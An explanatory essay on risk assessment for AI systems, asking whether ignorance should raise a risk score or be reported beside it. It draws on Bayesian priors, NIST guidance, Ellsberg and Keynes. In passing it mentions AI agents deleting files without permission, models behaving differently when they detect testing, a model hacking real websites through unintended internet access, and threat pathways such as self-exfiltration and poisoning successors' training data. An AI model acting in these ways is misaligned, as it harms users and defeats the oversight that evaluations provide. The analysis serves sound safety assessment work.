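# Should Ignorance Raise a Risk Score or Be Reported Separately?

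## What does a risk score measure, and where can ignorance enter it?

A risk assessment estimates how likely something is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. Engineers assess reactors, toxicologists assess chemicals, and the companies that build advanced AI now assess their models. The result is usually a number or a grade, such as "low" or "high", which people use to help decide whether to release a system, delay it or add safeguards.

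People who assess AI systems often have to grade a system's risk while knowing little about how it behaves. They can raise the grade because a poorly understood system may be worse than it looks, or they can leave the grade unchanged and report separately that the evidence is thin. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rates the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that act on aims or reasoning their developers and users would reject. In August 2026 it raised that rating from "very low" to "low", partly because of growing uncertainty, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

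Suppose a company has two AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Both would do the same job, and a harmful act by either would do the same amount of damage. Testers ran agent A 1,000 times, and it caused harm once, by deleting a customer's files without permission. They ran agent B only 10 times and saw no harm. Which agent should get the higher risk score?

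A has the higher observed failure rate, 0.1% against B's 0%. But ten clean runs are weak evidence that B is safe. An agent that deleted files in one run out of twenty, fifty times as often as A did, would still complete ten runs without an incident about 60% of the time. The testers therefore can't yet tell whether B is safer than A or far worse. Before they can calculate a score for B, they need a clearer idea of what the score is supposed to measure.

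### Probability and severity

A risk score is a number or grade that sums up how much harm to expect from something. Official definitions mostly base it on probability and severity. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) points out that the European Union's AI Act has nearly the same definition, combining the probability of harm with its severity.

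Neither definition specifies how to combine probability and severity. The simplest way is to multiply them. If A deletes files in 1 job out of 1,000 and each incident costs $2,000, the harm averages $2 a job. This average, which weights each possible outcome by its probability, is called expected harm. When an agent can go wrong in several ways, the assessor adds up the products. Suppose A also leaks a customer database once in a million jobs, at a cost of $5 million. That adds $5 a job, more than the $2 from deleted files, but a test of 1,000 runs would almost certainly not reveal the leak.

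Assessors who have no such numbers often use a risk matrix, a grid with grades of likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has an overall grade or colour. An assessor who can't tell whether an accident is "unlikely" or "possible" still has to pick a row. A cautious assessor picks the higher one, and the grid doesn't show that the choice was based on caution rather than evidence.

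Anthropic's August 2026 report borrows from both methods. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a LessWrong post, Anthropic defines misalignment risk as the expected total of catastrophic harm that its safeguards fail to prevent. It then splits the risk into kinds of misalignment and factors each into the probability that it occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that gets past the safeguards. This is an ordinary expected-harm formula, but its inputs are mostly words such as "somewhat low" and "very low", which can't be multiplied. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) accepts the definition as an accounting identity but doesn't know how anyone would calculate the total or use it. That objection seems fair, but the definition is still useful because it establishes that "low" describes an average that includes unlikely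 disasters, not just the outcome the assessor thinks most likely.

### Chance and ignorance

The probability in a risk score can reflect two quite different things.

One is chance, the variation that would remain even if the testers fully understood the system. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same agent given the same task may ask for permission in one run and delete the files in the next. Even a tester who knew that A's failure rate was exactly 1 in 1,000 couldn't say which run would go wrong, and further testing wouldn't change that.

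The other is ignorance, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more evidence could shrink. Under given conditions B has some failure rate. Perhaps it is 1 in 10,000 and perhaps it is 1 in 20, and the testers don't know because they stopped after ten runs. Another 990 runs would tell them a good deal. (The technical literature has "aleatory" for chance and "epistemic" for ignorance.)

Zanotti and colleagues use a fair die as the textbook example of chance with hardly any ignorance, since the gambler knows every outcome and its odds. We don't know this much about AI agents. *Risk Analysis Foundations* (Aven, Andersen and colleagues, 2015), a discussion paper by members of the Society for Risk Analysis, uses two kinds of probability to describe this more usual situation. A frequency is the fraction of times an event would occur over endless repetitions. A judgemental probability is an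 assessor's degree of belief, given what they know. An assessor can hold degrees of belief about an unknown frequency, and no one can do more than that for B.

Aven and colleagues explain a degree of belief of 0.1 by comparing it to drawing one particular ball from an urn of ten. Someone who has counted the balls and someone who has only a vague hunch about an AI agent can both arrive at 0.1, so a reader can't tell from the number alone whether it rests on evidence or a hunch.

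### The score, the label and the rule

Ignorance can make itself felt at three points between the test results and the decision.

Ignorance can change the score itself, which we call folding in. The assessor gives B a higher score than its clean record suggests, because ten runs are too few to rule out bad outcomes.

Ignorance can be reported separately, in a label beside the score. Aven and colleagues favour something like this. One of the risk descriptions they list has three parts: the consequences, a measure of uncertainty about them (usually a probability), and the background knowledge behind both, including a judgement of how strong that knowledge is. They would judge its strength by how well the assumptions hold up, how much relevant and reliable data there is, how far experts agree and how well people understand the phenomenon. They also discuss replacing a single probability with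 an interval, such as 0.05 to 0.3, which puts some of the information about ignorance into the score itself.

Ignorance can also change the decision rule, which turns a score into an action. The company might refuse to release any agent with fewer than 1,000 test runs, whatever its score. Aven and colleagues list containment, safety factors and backup devices as risk management strategies for dealing with uncertainty and possible surprises. A company can adopt any of these without changing its estimate of the danger.

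Suppose the company normally releases any agent with an estimated failure rate below 0.5%. The two agents then look like this:

| Where ignorance acts | Agent A (1 harmful act in 1,000 runs) | Agent B (none in 10 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| The score | About 0.1% | Above 0%, perhaps well above A |
| A label beside the score | 0.1%, strong evidence | 0%, weak evidence |
| The decision rule | 0.1%, release | 0%, hold until 1,000 runs are complete |

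The 0% is only there to simplify the comparison. No sensible assessor believes that B can never do harm, and someone who reports evidence separately still needs a believable estimate to attach the evidence label to.

Folding ignorance into the score gives the reader a single figure to compare with the limit. But if B comes out at 2%, the reader can't tell whether testers saw it misbehave or simply didn't test it much, and those two situations call for different responses. A label shows the difference, but the reader then has to decide how a weakly supported 0% compares with a well-supported 0.1%, and the label provides no method for doing that. The decision rule avoids the comparison, because the company only has to decide that ten runs are too few, not which agent is more dangerous. The rule still needs a confidence rating, or at least a count of tests, to work from.

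A company can do all of this at once. But if it raises B's score because B has had few tests, and then applies a stricter limit for the same reason, it penalizes B twice.

### What the assessor doesn't know

So far B's problem has been too few tests. This is the easiest kind of ignorance to deal with, because the testers know which tests are missing and can run them. Two other kinds are harder, and they affect A as much as B.

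Tests may not resemble real use. Suppose all of A's 1,000 runs took place in a mock office with fake files. Another 100,000 runs there would give a more precise estimate of how A behaves in that mock office, but would not show whether it behaves the same way in a real one. NIST warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in operation. One reason specific to AI models is evaluation awareness, which means that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes.

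Testers can also be wrong about their own test conditions. Thezvi recounts that in one Anthropic evaluation, a model had open internet access 141,006 times when it should have had none, and it hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only through a large retrospective review. The label "strong evidence" beside A's score therefore applies only to A under test conditions as the testers understood them.

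Zanotti and colleagues explain why general-purpose AI is so prone to dangers that nobody has listed. To estimate a risk, an assessor has to know what could go wrong, who would be exposed and how vulnerable they are. These are hard to know in advance for a system that people can use for almost any task. An assessor can't assign a probability to an event that no one has foreseen, and even a danger that everyone foresees may lack a usable probability. Zanotti and colleagues note that it is easy to predict that someone will trick a code-writing model into producing malware, but not clear how to estimate the probability before large-scale release.

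Anthropic's report does include this kind of ignorance in its risk formula. The report lists eight pathways to catastrophe, among them a model copying itself out of the company's control and a model poisoning the training data of its successors. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the formula also has a separate term for harm through unlisted pathways. Anthropic rates that term low, under the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient". The post calls the argument unsatisfying because it amounts to the company having tried its best to think of pathways. Thezvi objects to how Anthropic uses the list. If a developer has worked out its defence against eight known dangers one by one, its success with those eight is poor evidence about a ninth. The objection is good, but it doesn't yield an estimate for the ninth danger, so an assessor who accepts it knows that "low" is badly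 supported and has no figure to replace it with.

These differences affect whether ignorance should go into the score or be reported separately. Given some starting assumptions, a statistician can adjust a failure rate to account for having only ten runs. Deciding how closely a mock office resembles a real one takes judgement, and two competent assessors may adjust the score by very different amounts. Any addition to the score for unlisted dangers is close to a guess.

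### What NIST says about risks that cannot be measured

NIST's *Framing Risk* says that an inability to measure AI risks appropriately does not imply that a system "necessarily poses either a high or low risk". A company therefore can't conclude that a system is safe because it measured no harm, as it may be tempted to do after B's ten clean runs, nor can a critic conclude that a system is dangerous because nobody has measured its risks.

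It doesn't specify what score the assessor should give. Even "medium" is a claim about the system. The word "necessarily" also allows for cases where missing evidence should affect the score. For example, if the company's earlier agents of the same type misbehaved about once in 50 runs, ten clean runs are too few to justify disregarding that history, and a score near zero for B would be wrong.

NIST's recommended actions don't settle the question either. *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter that lists them, recommends that developers document the risks that they "will not – or cannot" measure, test under conditions similar to deployment, and record how far the results generalise. Where no metric exists yet, they should consider other ways of tracking the risk. These steps are close to separate reporting. But the same list also says developers should demonstrate that any system they deploy is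 safe and that its remaining risk is within their tolerance. A company that can't measure a risk will struggle to demonstrate this, so a strict reader would hold B back without anyone having called it dangerous. On that reading, ignorance enters through the decision rule. NIST prescribes no level of tolerance, so the company decides how strict to be.

NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The framework now carries a notice that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of those edits concerns measurement.

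NIST also has companies rank documented risks for treatment by impact, likelihood and the resources or methods available. The criteria don't include the quality of the evidence behind the likelihood. If an assessor thinks a poorly understood risk deserves attention and has only this ranking to work with, an obvious way to draw attention to it is to raise its stated likelihood.

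## Does expected harm already take ignorance into account?

Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief. A Bayesian would object to raising a risk score to penalize ignorance, because a well-made probability already accounts for ignorance and the penalty would count it twice.

Take two new agents, C and D. Testers know that C fails in 1% of its runs. They don't know D's failure rate, but they think there is a 90% chance that it is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 9.1%. To get the probability that D fails on its next run, they weight each possible rate by how likely it is:

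0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 9.1% = 0.09% + 0.91% = 1%

D gets the same score as C. Nearly all of D's 1% comes from the possibility that D is a bad agent, which the testers can't yet rule out. Doubling the score because they know so little about D would count that possibility twice and predict too many failures. If the company had 1,000 agents like D, 900 of them good and 100 bad, and ran each one once, about 10 would fail, the same number as with 1,000 copies of C, but a score of 2% would predict 20.

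Engineers who assess safety-critical software do this calculation over a continuous range of possible failure rates. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) uses f(p) for how strongly an expert believes in each failure rate p. The probability of failure on the next use is then the integral of p × f(p) from 0 to 1, which is the average failure rate weighted by the expert's beliefs. Bishop and colleagues point out that this one number covers both chance and ignorance.

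Someone may still prefer C because they dislike unknown odds (ambiguity aversion), but that preference only affects how they choose between options with equal scores.

The double-counting argument is correct for a score that really is an average of this kind. Many reported scores aren't.

### Scoring agents A and B

Agent A caused harm once in 1,000 runs, and agent B caused none in 10. To average over their possible failure rates, the testers need a prior, which is their set of beliefs about the rate before they see any results. A common choice is a Beta distribution, which has two settings, a and b. These work like harmful and harmless runs that the testers have already seen in their imagination. After k harmful runs out of n real ones, the average failure rate is

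(a + k) / (a + b + n)

If the testers start by considering every failure rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, then a and b are both 1. A's score is 2/1,002, or about 0.2%, and B's is 1/12, or about 8.3%, so B looks roughly forty times worse.

If they instead start from Beta(0.01, 9.99), which has an average of 0.1% and counts as much as ten runs, A scores 1.01/1,010, or 0.1%, and B scores 0.01/20, or 0.05%. B now looks twice as safe as A on the same test results.

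A company whose earlier agents misbehaved about once in 50 runs might prefer a third prior, Beta(0.2, 9.8), with an average of 2%.

| Prior | Average before testing | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 0.2% | 8.3% |
| Beta(0.2, 9.8) | 2% | 0.12% | 1% |
| Beta(0.01, 9.99) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.05% |

The uniform prior has an average of 50%, and hardly anyone would build an agent that they expected to cause harm in half its runs. It is therefore a less modest choice than it can seem for someone who knows nothing. Using Beta(0.01, 9.99) would require a good record from very similar agents. For a new kind of AI system, competent people could disagree about which of these priors fits best.

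Ignorance pulls the score towards the prior, which can be higher or lower than the test result. In all three rows it raises B's score above the 0% that testers observed, which may be why people think ignorance raises scores. But an agent that failed twice in ten runs would score 11% under Beta(0.2, 9.8), not 20%, because the testers would attribute part of its failure rate to bad luck.

A's score hardly depends on the prior. B's varies by a factor of more than 150, and with a release limit of 0.5%, B passes under one prior and fails under the other two. So the score reflects the testers' ignorance, but it doesn't show how much of the figure came from the prior. A Bayesian can fix this by publishing the prior and the whole distribution, which is a form of separate reporting.

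### When the spread matters as well as the average

C and D are equally likely to fail on their next run. Over 100 runs they differ a great deal:

| Over 100 runs | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 19% |
| Chance of five or more failures | 0.3% | 9.6% |

For C, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^100. For D, the testers do the same calculation at each possible rate and then average: 0.9 × (1 − 0.999^100) + 0.1 × (1 − 0.909^100). D's runs all share one unknown rate. If D is good, it will probably complete all 100 runs without a failure, and if it is bad, it will probably fail about nine times.

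Which agent is more dangerous depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If every failure costs $2,000, the expected cost is $2,000 for both. If the failure is leaking a customer database, most of the damage comes with the first leak, and D is the better choice even though the testers know less about it. But if the company's staff can repair one or two failures and would be overwhelmed by a cluster, D is worse. For example, if harm grows with the square of the number of failures, so that three failures do nine times the damage of one, expected harm is about 2.0 units for C and 9.2 for D.

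By Jensen's inequality, a wider spread of possible failure rates around the same average raises expected harm if harm is convex, meaning that each additional failure does more damage than the one before it. A wider spread lowers expected harm if each additional failure does less damage than the last, and makes no difference if every failure does the same damage. Some harms fit none of these descriptions. For example, D is the greater risk to a company that goes bankrupt at its fifth failure, and C is the greater risk to one that goes bankrupt at its first.

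The 9.2 is still an ordinary expected harm, so none of this is an exception to the double-counting argument. The mistake would be to combine D's two possible rates into a single rate of 1% before calculating the damage. Bishop and colleagues similarly warn that a prior that is cautious about a system's next use generally isn't the cautious one for its chance of surviving a whole working life. Convexity therefore can't justify a flat increase for ignorance, because the right correction depends on the kind of harm and may be downwards.

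### Most likely is not the same as average

People asked for a failure rate often give the value they think most likely. For a rate that can't be below zero but could be many times higher than that value, the average is usually higher than the most likely value.

In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) calculated how much greater uncertainty about a system's failure rate raises the average. They used an industrial standard that sorts safety systems into bands, each covering a tenfold range of failure rates. They held the most likely rate at 0.003 failures per use, inside the band from 0.001 to 0.01, and widened the spread around it, using a distribution that is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. The average rose from 0.004 with a narrow spread to 0.01 with the widest, which is at the edge of the next, worse band. An assessor with the widest spread would still be about 67%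 sure that the system belonged in the better band.

They also asked 12 experts to judge a real type of safety system. Three gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that it was in the band or better, yet the average failure rate implied by their beliefs was again about 0.01, on the boundary.

Bloomfield and colleagues say that safety assessors already tend to move a system down one band when the evidence is uncertain. Their results give this practice some support. Lowering the grade corrects an omission if the original grade reflects the most likely rate, but it counts the uncertainty twice if the grade already reflects the average. The size of the correction also depends on their choice to hold the most likely rate fixed as the spread grew, which let the average move.

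### If the argument behind the score is wrong

A probability can be a proper average over every rate the assessor considered and still leave out the chance that the assessor's reasoning is wrong. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, a figure that is right only if the report's argument is sound.

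Call the catastrophe X, and let A stand for the argument being sound. Either the argument is sound or it isn't, so there are two separate ways for X to happen, and their probabilities add up:

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X if A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound, which it puts at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The possibility that the argument is sound still contributes about one in a billion to the total risk, while the possibility that it is flawed adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is therefore about a thousand times the report's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a flaw.

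One in a thousand is a modest error rate to assume for scientific work. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals got as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

A flaw could mean that the true probability is lower rather than higher. But when an estimate is already close to zero, there is almost no room below it, so nearly any alternative is higher. For an estimate of 10%, a small chance of a flaw might only change the figure to 10.001%. The formula therefore matters most for claims that a disaster is extremely unlikely.

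The difficult term is P(X if not A), as one of the paper's own examples shows. A safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States put the chance of creating a dangerous particle at less than two in a billion per year. The analysis took around 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, found a flaw. The Earth's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than the analysis had assumed, because nobody would be here to observe the alternative. Yet their corrected limit on the risk was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original, so the flaw in the argument apparently didn't mean that the collider was more dangerous.

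Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what value to give this term. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies their reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider and suggests a chance of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 that the safety assessment contains an error. It then uses this chance as the main part of an upper bound on the risk. The bound is valid, but the actual risk is that high only if an error in the assessment guarantees a disaster.

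The formula also applies to agent A, whose 1,000 runs all took place in a mock office. Suppose A's failure rate is 0.1% if the mock office is a good guide to real ones, and the testers see a 10% chance that it isn't. If they think A would fail 2% of the time in that case, its score is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2%, or 0.29%, and the company can release it under the 0.5% limit. If they think A would fail 5% of the time, the score is 0.59% and the company can't. The decision therefore depends on the testers' estimate of how often A would fail if the mock office is a poor guide, and the runs there provide no evidence for that estimate.

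So the formula is a good reason to include the chance of a mistaken argument, but a poor guide to how much to add. It does hold up well when applied to the argument for it. Ord and colleagues suppose a 90% chance that their own reasoning is wrong and that the report's figure of one in a billion should be taken at face value. The remaining 10% still raises the estimate to about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure. They also recommend adding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first, since both would then have to fail for a disaster to happen. For A, this could mean tests in an environment built by different people.

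### What 95% confidence is worth

Software assessors often state how confident they are that a system stays within a limit, for example "95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.001". Confidence here means the probability that the claim is true, not a grade for the quality of the evidence. What does such a statement imply about the chance of failure on the next use?

Bloomfield and colleagues derived the worst possible answer. The assessor puts 95% of their belief somewhere between 0 and 0.001, and the worst place for it is exactly 0.001. The other 5% is somewhere between 0.001 and 1, and the worst place for that is 1, meaning a system that fails every time. The average is

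0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05095

or about 5%. With y for the limit and x for the doubt, the general formula is (1 − x)y + x, which equals x + y − xy.

This is fifty times the limit that the assessor was 95% sure about. Lowering the limit hardly helps, because 95% confidence in a failure rate below one in a million would still give 5%. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that an expert would need 99.91% confidence that the rate is below 0.0001 to get the result down to 0.001. They doubt that real experts would ever express the even higher confidence needed for stricter limits, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

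How much of the 5% comes from assuming that a system outside the limit always fails? Nearly all of it. Here is the same calculation with milder assumptions, leaving the 95% at exactly 0.1%:

| True failure rate if the claim is wrong | Average failure rate |
|---|---|
| Barely above 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1% (wrong by a factor of 10) | 0.15% |
| 10% (wrong by a factor of 100) | 0.6% |
| 100% (fails every time) | 5.1% |

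Bloomfield and colleagues mention the assumption that the claim is wrong by no more than a factor of 100, but think it harder to defend. A more generous assumption is that the failure rate has a 95% chance of being zero and a 5% chance of being barely above the limit, which gives an average of only 0.005%. The same stated confidence can therefore give scores that differ by a factor of 1,000. An assessor who reports only "95% confident", without saying how bad the other 5% might be, hasn't given enough information to calculate expected harm.

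A little testing removes the most extreme possibility. A system that always fails can't pass a single test, so the first clean run rules it out. Bishop and colleagues, who call the bound too conservative to be useful when it rests on prior beliefs alone, recalculated it for an expert who starts out 95% confident in a failure rate below 0.0005:

| Failure-free tests | Worst-case average failure rate |
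|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 0.23% |
| 100 | 0.069% |
| 1,000 | 0.052% |

Ten clean runs, as many as B has had, cut the worst case by a factor of more than 20. Ten clean runs were weak evidence earlier, but their effect depends on what the testers believed beforehand. This expert was already 95% sure of a very low rate, so the tests only had to address the remaining 5% of doubt. The tests also count only if they resemble real use and the testers notice every failure, an assumption the mock office calls into question.

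The bound is a useful check on some claims about AI. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a trial safety case for a coding agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5. Its main claim is that the agent's probability of causing unacceptable harm over three months is less than 1 in 10,000. The case is a work in progress, meant to support a decision about funding further work, not deployment. Suppose its assessors eventually became 99% confident in the claim. On the worst assumption, that harm is certain if the claim is false, the probability of unacceptable harm would be about 1%, a hundred times the limit. If they could show that, even if the claim is false, the probability is at most 100 times the limit, the overall probability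 would be about 2 in 10,000, still twice the limit.

Bloomfield's later paper with Rushby, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), treats probability as only one of four perspectives on whether to trust a safety case. The others are the case's logical soundness, attempts to argue against it, and the risks that remain.

### A point estimate and a full distribution

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a statistical argument with a system that analyses business processes. The system's risk score, based on tests and field data, is 0.18. The organisation considers the system acceptable because the score is below its limit of 0.25.

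Their example doesn't say what the score measures. Suppose it is the share of test cases in which the system did something harmful. The organisation would then record 0.18 whether it found 9 harmful cases out of 50 or 900 out of 5,000. Starting from a uniform prior, the testers should see about a 15% chance that the true share is above 0.25 after the smaller test, and practically no chance after the larger one.

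The difference barely affects expected harm. The averages are about 19% and 18%, both under the limit, so an organisation that cares only about the average can accept the system on either set of tests. But if it chose 25% as a level that the true rate must not exceed, it needs to know about the 15% chance that the rate is higher, which the 18% average doesn't show. Leaving this out is strange, because Lee and colleagues recommend confidence bounds for this type of argument.

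Their case study has a similar problem. A government office tried replacing one of two human reviewers of supplier bids with an AI model. In 200 synthetic cases, the human pair was inconsistent 3.0% of the time and the human-AI pair 2.8%, against a limit of 5%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the new arrangement is no worse and slightly better. Their resampling check reasonably supports the claim that the rate is below 5%. But if the percentages are shares of the 200 cases, the human-AI pair's advantage is less than half a case, which is too small to support "slightly better".

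In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated the yearly economic damage from each, with and without AI to help the attackers. They kept the whole distribution for each estimate. Each model multiplies together the number of attackers, the attacks each one attempts per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage if it does.

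Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how far AI would change these inputs in one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For each input, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. Murray and colleagues fitted a distribution to each answer. A computer then picked one expert at random, drew a value for every input from that expert's distributions, and multiplied the values together, repeating the process many times. The width of the resulting spread of values for expected yearly damage represents the experts' ignorance.

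Murray and colleagues didn't just multiply the best guesses, because experts tend to give the most likely value, and a product of most likely values is neither the average nor the most likely value of the total. Multiplying everyone's highest plausible values would instead overstate the total, because the caution in each estimate would compound. Experts' beliefs can also be very lopsided. For the scenario without AI, they put the most likely number of criminal groups carrying out this kind of attack at 10, with a plausible range from 1 to 40.

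In the human experts' results, at least three quarters of the simulated damage values were below the average, because a minority of very bad ones pulled it up. A median would have left out most of their effect. In almost all the scenarios, the spread grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable.

These results come about as close as anyone has to including ignorance in an AI risk score the way a Bayesian would want, but Murray and colleagues still advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. One weakness they identify is that people are bad at estimating rare, extreme losses, which may account for much of the expected harm. They add that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount. That preference makes sense for convex harms, since two scenarios with the same average can differ as much as C and D do.

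The other eight scenarios used a language model to simulate several experts. In two of them, espionage by highly capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies, expected damage fell when attackers got access to the best AI of late 2025. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder such skilled attackers. They also often gave much narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates without AI, which removed the high values that had raised the average. Part of the drop in the score therefore came from the simulated experts stating less uncertainty, although they had no new evidence about the attackers.

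## Is it rational to avoid an option because its risks are poorly known?

A Bayesian sees no reason to avoid an option just because its odds are unknown, since a properly calculated average already accounts for ignorance. Many people avoid such options anyway, including some who know the Bayesian argument well. Economists and philosophers still disagree about whether this is a mistake.

Suppose a company can use either of two AI systems for the same job, and every failure costs the same. System K has a long record and fails 2% of the time. System U is new, and its testers know only that it fails between 0.5% and 3% of the time. If they have no reason to favour either end, their best estimate is the midpoint, 1.75%. Over 1,000 jobs, the company should expect 20 failures from K and 17.5 from U. Could it still be reasonable to choose K?

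### Ellsberg's urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, the economist Daniel Ellsberg (1961) describes an urn that holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and you can bet on its colour:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
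| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people choose bet I, which has a 1/3 chance of winning, over bet II, whose chance could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Most people also choose bet IV, which has a 2/3 chance of winning, over bet III, whose chance could be anywhere from 1/3 to 1.

No set of probabilities fits both choices, though each looks sensible alone. Let r, b and y be the probabilities a person assigns to red, black and yellow. If they prefer I to II because it is more likely to win, then r > b. If they prefer IV to III for the same reason, then b + y > r + y. Subtracting y gives b > r, which contradicts the first choice. Pessimism about the number of black balls doesn't explain the pattern either, because fewer black balls means more yellow ones, which would make III a better bet than IV.

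The choices violate the sure-thing principle, an axiom of the statistician Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice. I and II pay the same if the ball is yellow, and so do III and IV. Under the principle, an outcome that pays the same under both options shouldn't affect the choice between them, so anyone who prefers I to II should also prefer III to IV.

Ellsberg also describes two urns of 100 balls each. One has 50 red and 50 black, and the other has an unknown mixture of red and black. Most people don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to draw from the known urn whichever colour it is. If they were choosing by probability, they would have to think red and black each had less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn, which is impossible because the two chances must add up to 100%. Many people still prefer the known urn when it has only 49 balls of the winning colour, so they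 will accept slightly worse odds to know what the odds are.

Ellsberg gathered these answers informally. He reports that several economists, among them Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms, but that many thoughtful people stuck to their choices even after he showed them that these conflicted with the axioms. Savage himself still did so when Ellsberg last tested him. Their persistence is good evidence that people aren't just being careless, but it doesn't show that they are right.

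Ellsberg imagines a critic who accuses the cautious person of "double-counting" the worst possibilities. A Bayesian makes the same objection to raising a risk score. The cautious person replies that their best estimate is based on little information. They would "back it if we were betting with pennies", but when the stakes are high they also want to know how much they might reasonably expect to lose.

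According to Ellsberg, there is no obvious basis for saying that this caution leads to worse results in the long run. For K and U, there can be such a basis. Suppose the company faces 100 such choices, each covering 1,000 jobs, and the midpoint is right on average. If it always takes the known system, it should expect 2,000 failures, compared with 1,750 if it always takes the new one. But if the testers' ranges all share a flaw, such as an unrealistic test environment, the errors won't cancel out. If every new system fails 3% of the time, always taking the new one would lead to 3,000 failures. So the long-run argument against caution is strong when a company has a record of good estimates for similar systems, and much weaker when it doesn't.

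### The evidence behind a probability

Forty years before Ellsberg, John Maynard Keynes compared two urns in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). One has equal numbers of black and white balls. The other has an unknown proportion, with each ball as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing a white ball is 1/2 for both urns, but Keynes says the argument for this figure has more weight when we know the proportions.

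Probability depends on the balance of evidence for and against a claim, while weight depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. If U runs another 50 jobs, the weight increases whatever the results, but its estimated failure rate should fall if it has no failures and rise if it has five.

More weight usually means a narrower range of possible values, but not always. Keynes gives the example of a quantity that could be anything from 5 to 9. New evidence rules out 6 and 7, and the remaining probability is more spread out than before. Similarly, U's testers might believe that it fails 1% to 2% of the time, then learn that they had left out a type of job and widen the range to 0.5% to 3%.

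Weight is also hard to compare. A set of 1,000 runs has more weight than its first 100, because it includes them. It is much harder to say whether 1,000 runs in a mock office have more weight than 50 runs in a real one. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*, notes that there is still no generally accepted way to formalise weight. He defends the philosopher Henry Kyburg's suggestion to measure it by how imprecise the probability is. Any such measure has to deal with cases like the testers' discovery, where learning more widens the range.

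Keynes wasn't sure how much weight should affect decisions. He first doubted that the idea had much practical significance, but later in the book he said that it seemed relevant and that, other things being equal, there is a good deal to be said for the action whose results we know most about. He wrote down a formula that combines probability, weight and risk in a single coefficient, but he didn't expect such a formula to give the answer, because he could find no principle for how much weight should count. A company that raises a risk score because evidence is thin needs such a principle.

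The philosopher James Joyce makes a similar distinction between the balance and the weight of evidence in *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005). He argues that when evidence is thin, a set of probabilities can represent a person's beliefs better than a single one. Someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias might consider every bias equally likely. They must then believe that the probability of getting fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses is exactly 17/101, but their evidence doesn't support such a precise number. By the same reasoning, U's testers should report only the range, 0.5% to 3%, because they don't know enough to justify a single figure of 1.75%.

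Joyce's criticism of false precision seems right, but someone who uses a set of priors still has to choose which ones to include. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* discusses an objection by the philosophers Roger White and Aron Vallinder that people who start with a very wide set can fail to learn from evidence. Suppose a tester knows nothing about a system and allows every Beta prior, the kind of starting belief used earlier for agents A and B. After 1,000 clean runs, the average failure rate under a given prior is a / (a + b + 1,000). If a is a billion and b is 1, this is still almost 100%. Other priors in the set give almost 0%, so the tester's range is the same as it was before the runs. To learn anything, the tester has to exclude priors that the evidence barely changes, which requires the kind of judgement about priors that the set was meant to avoid.

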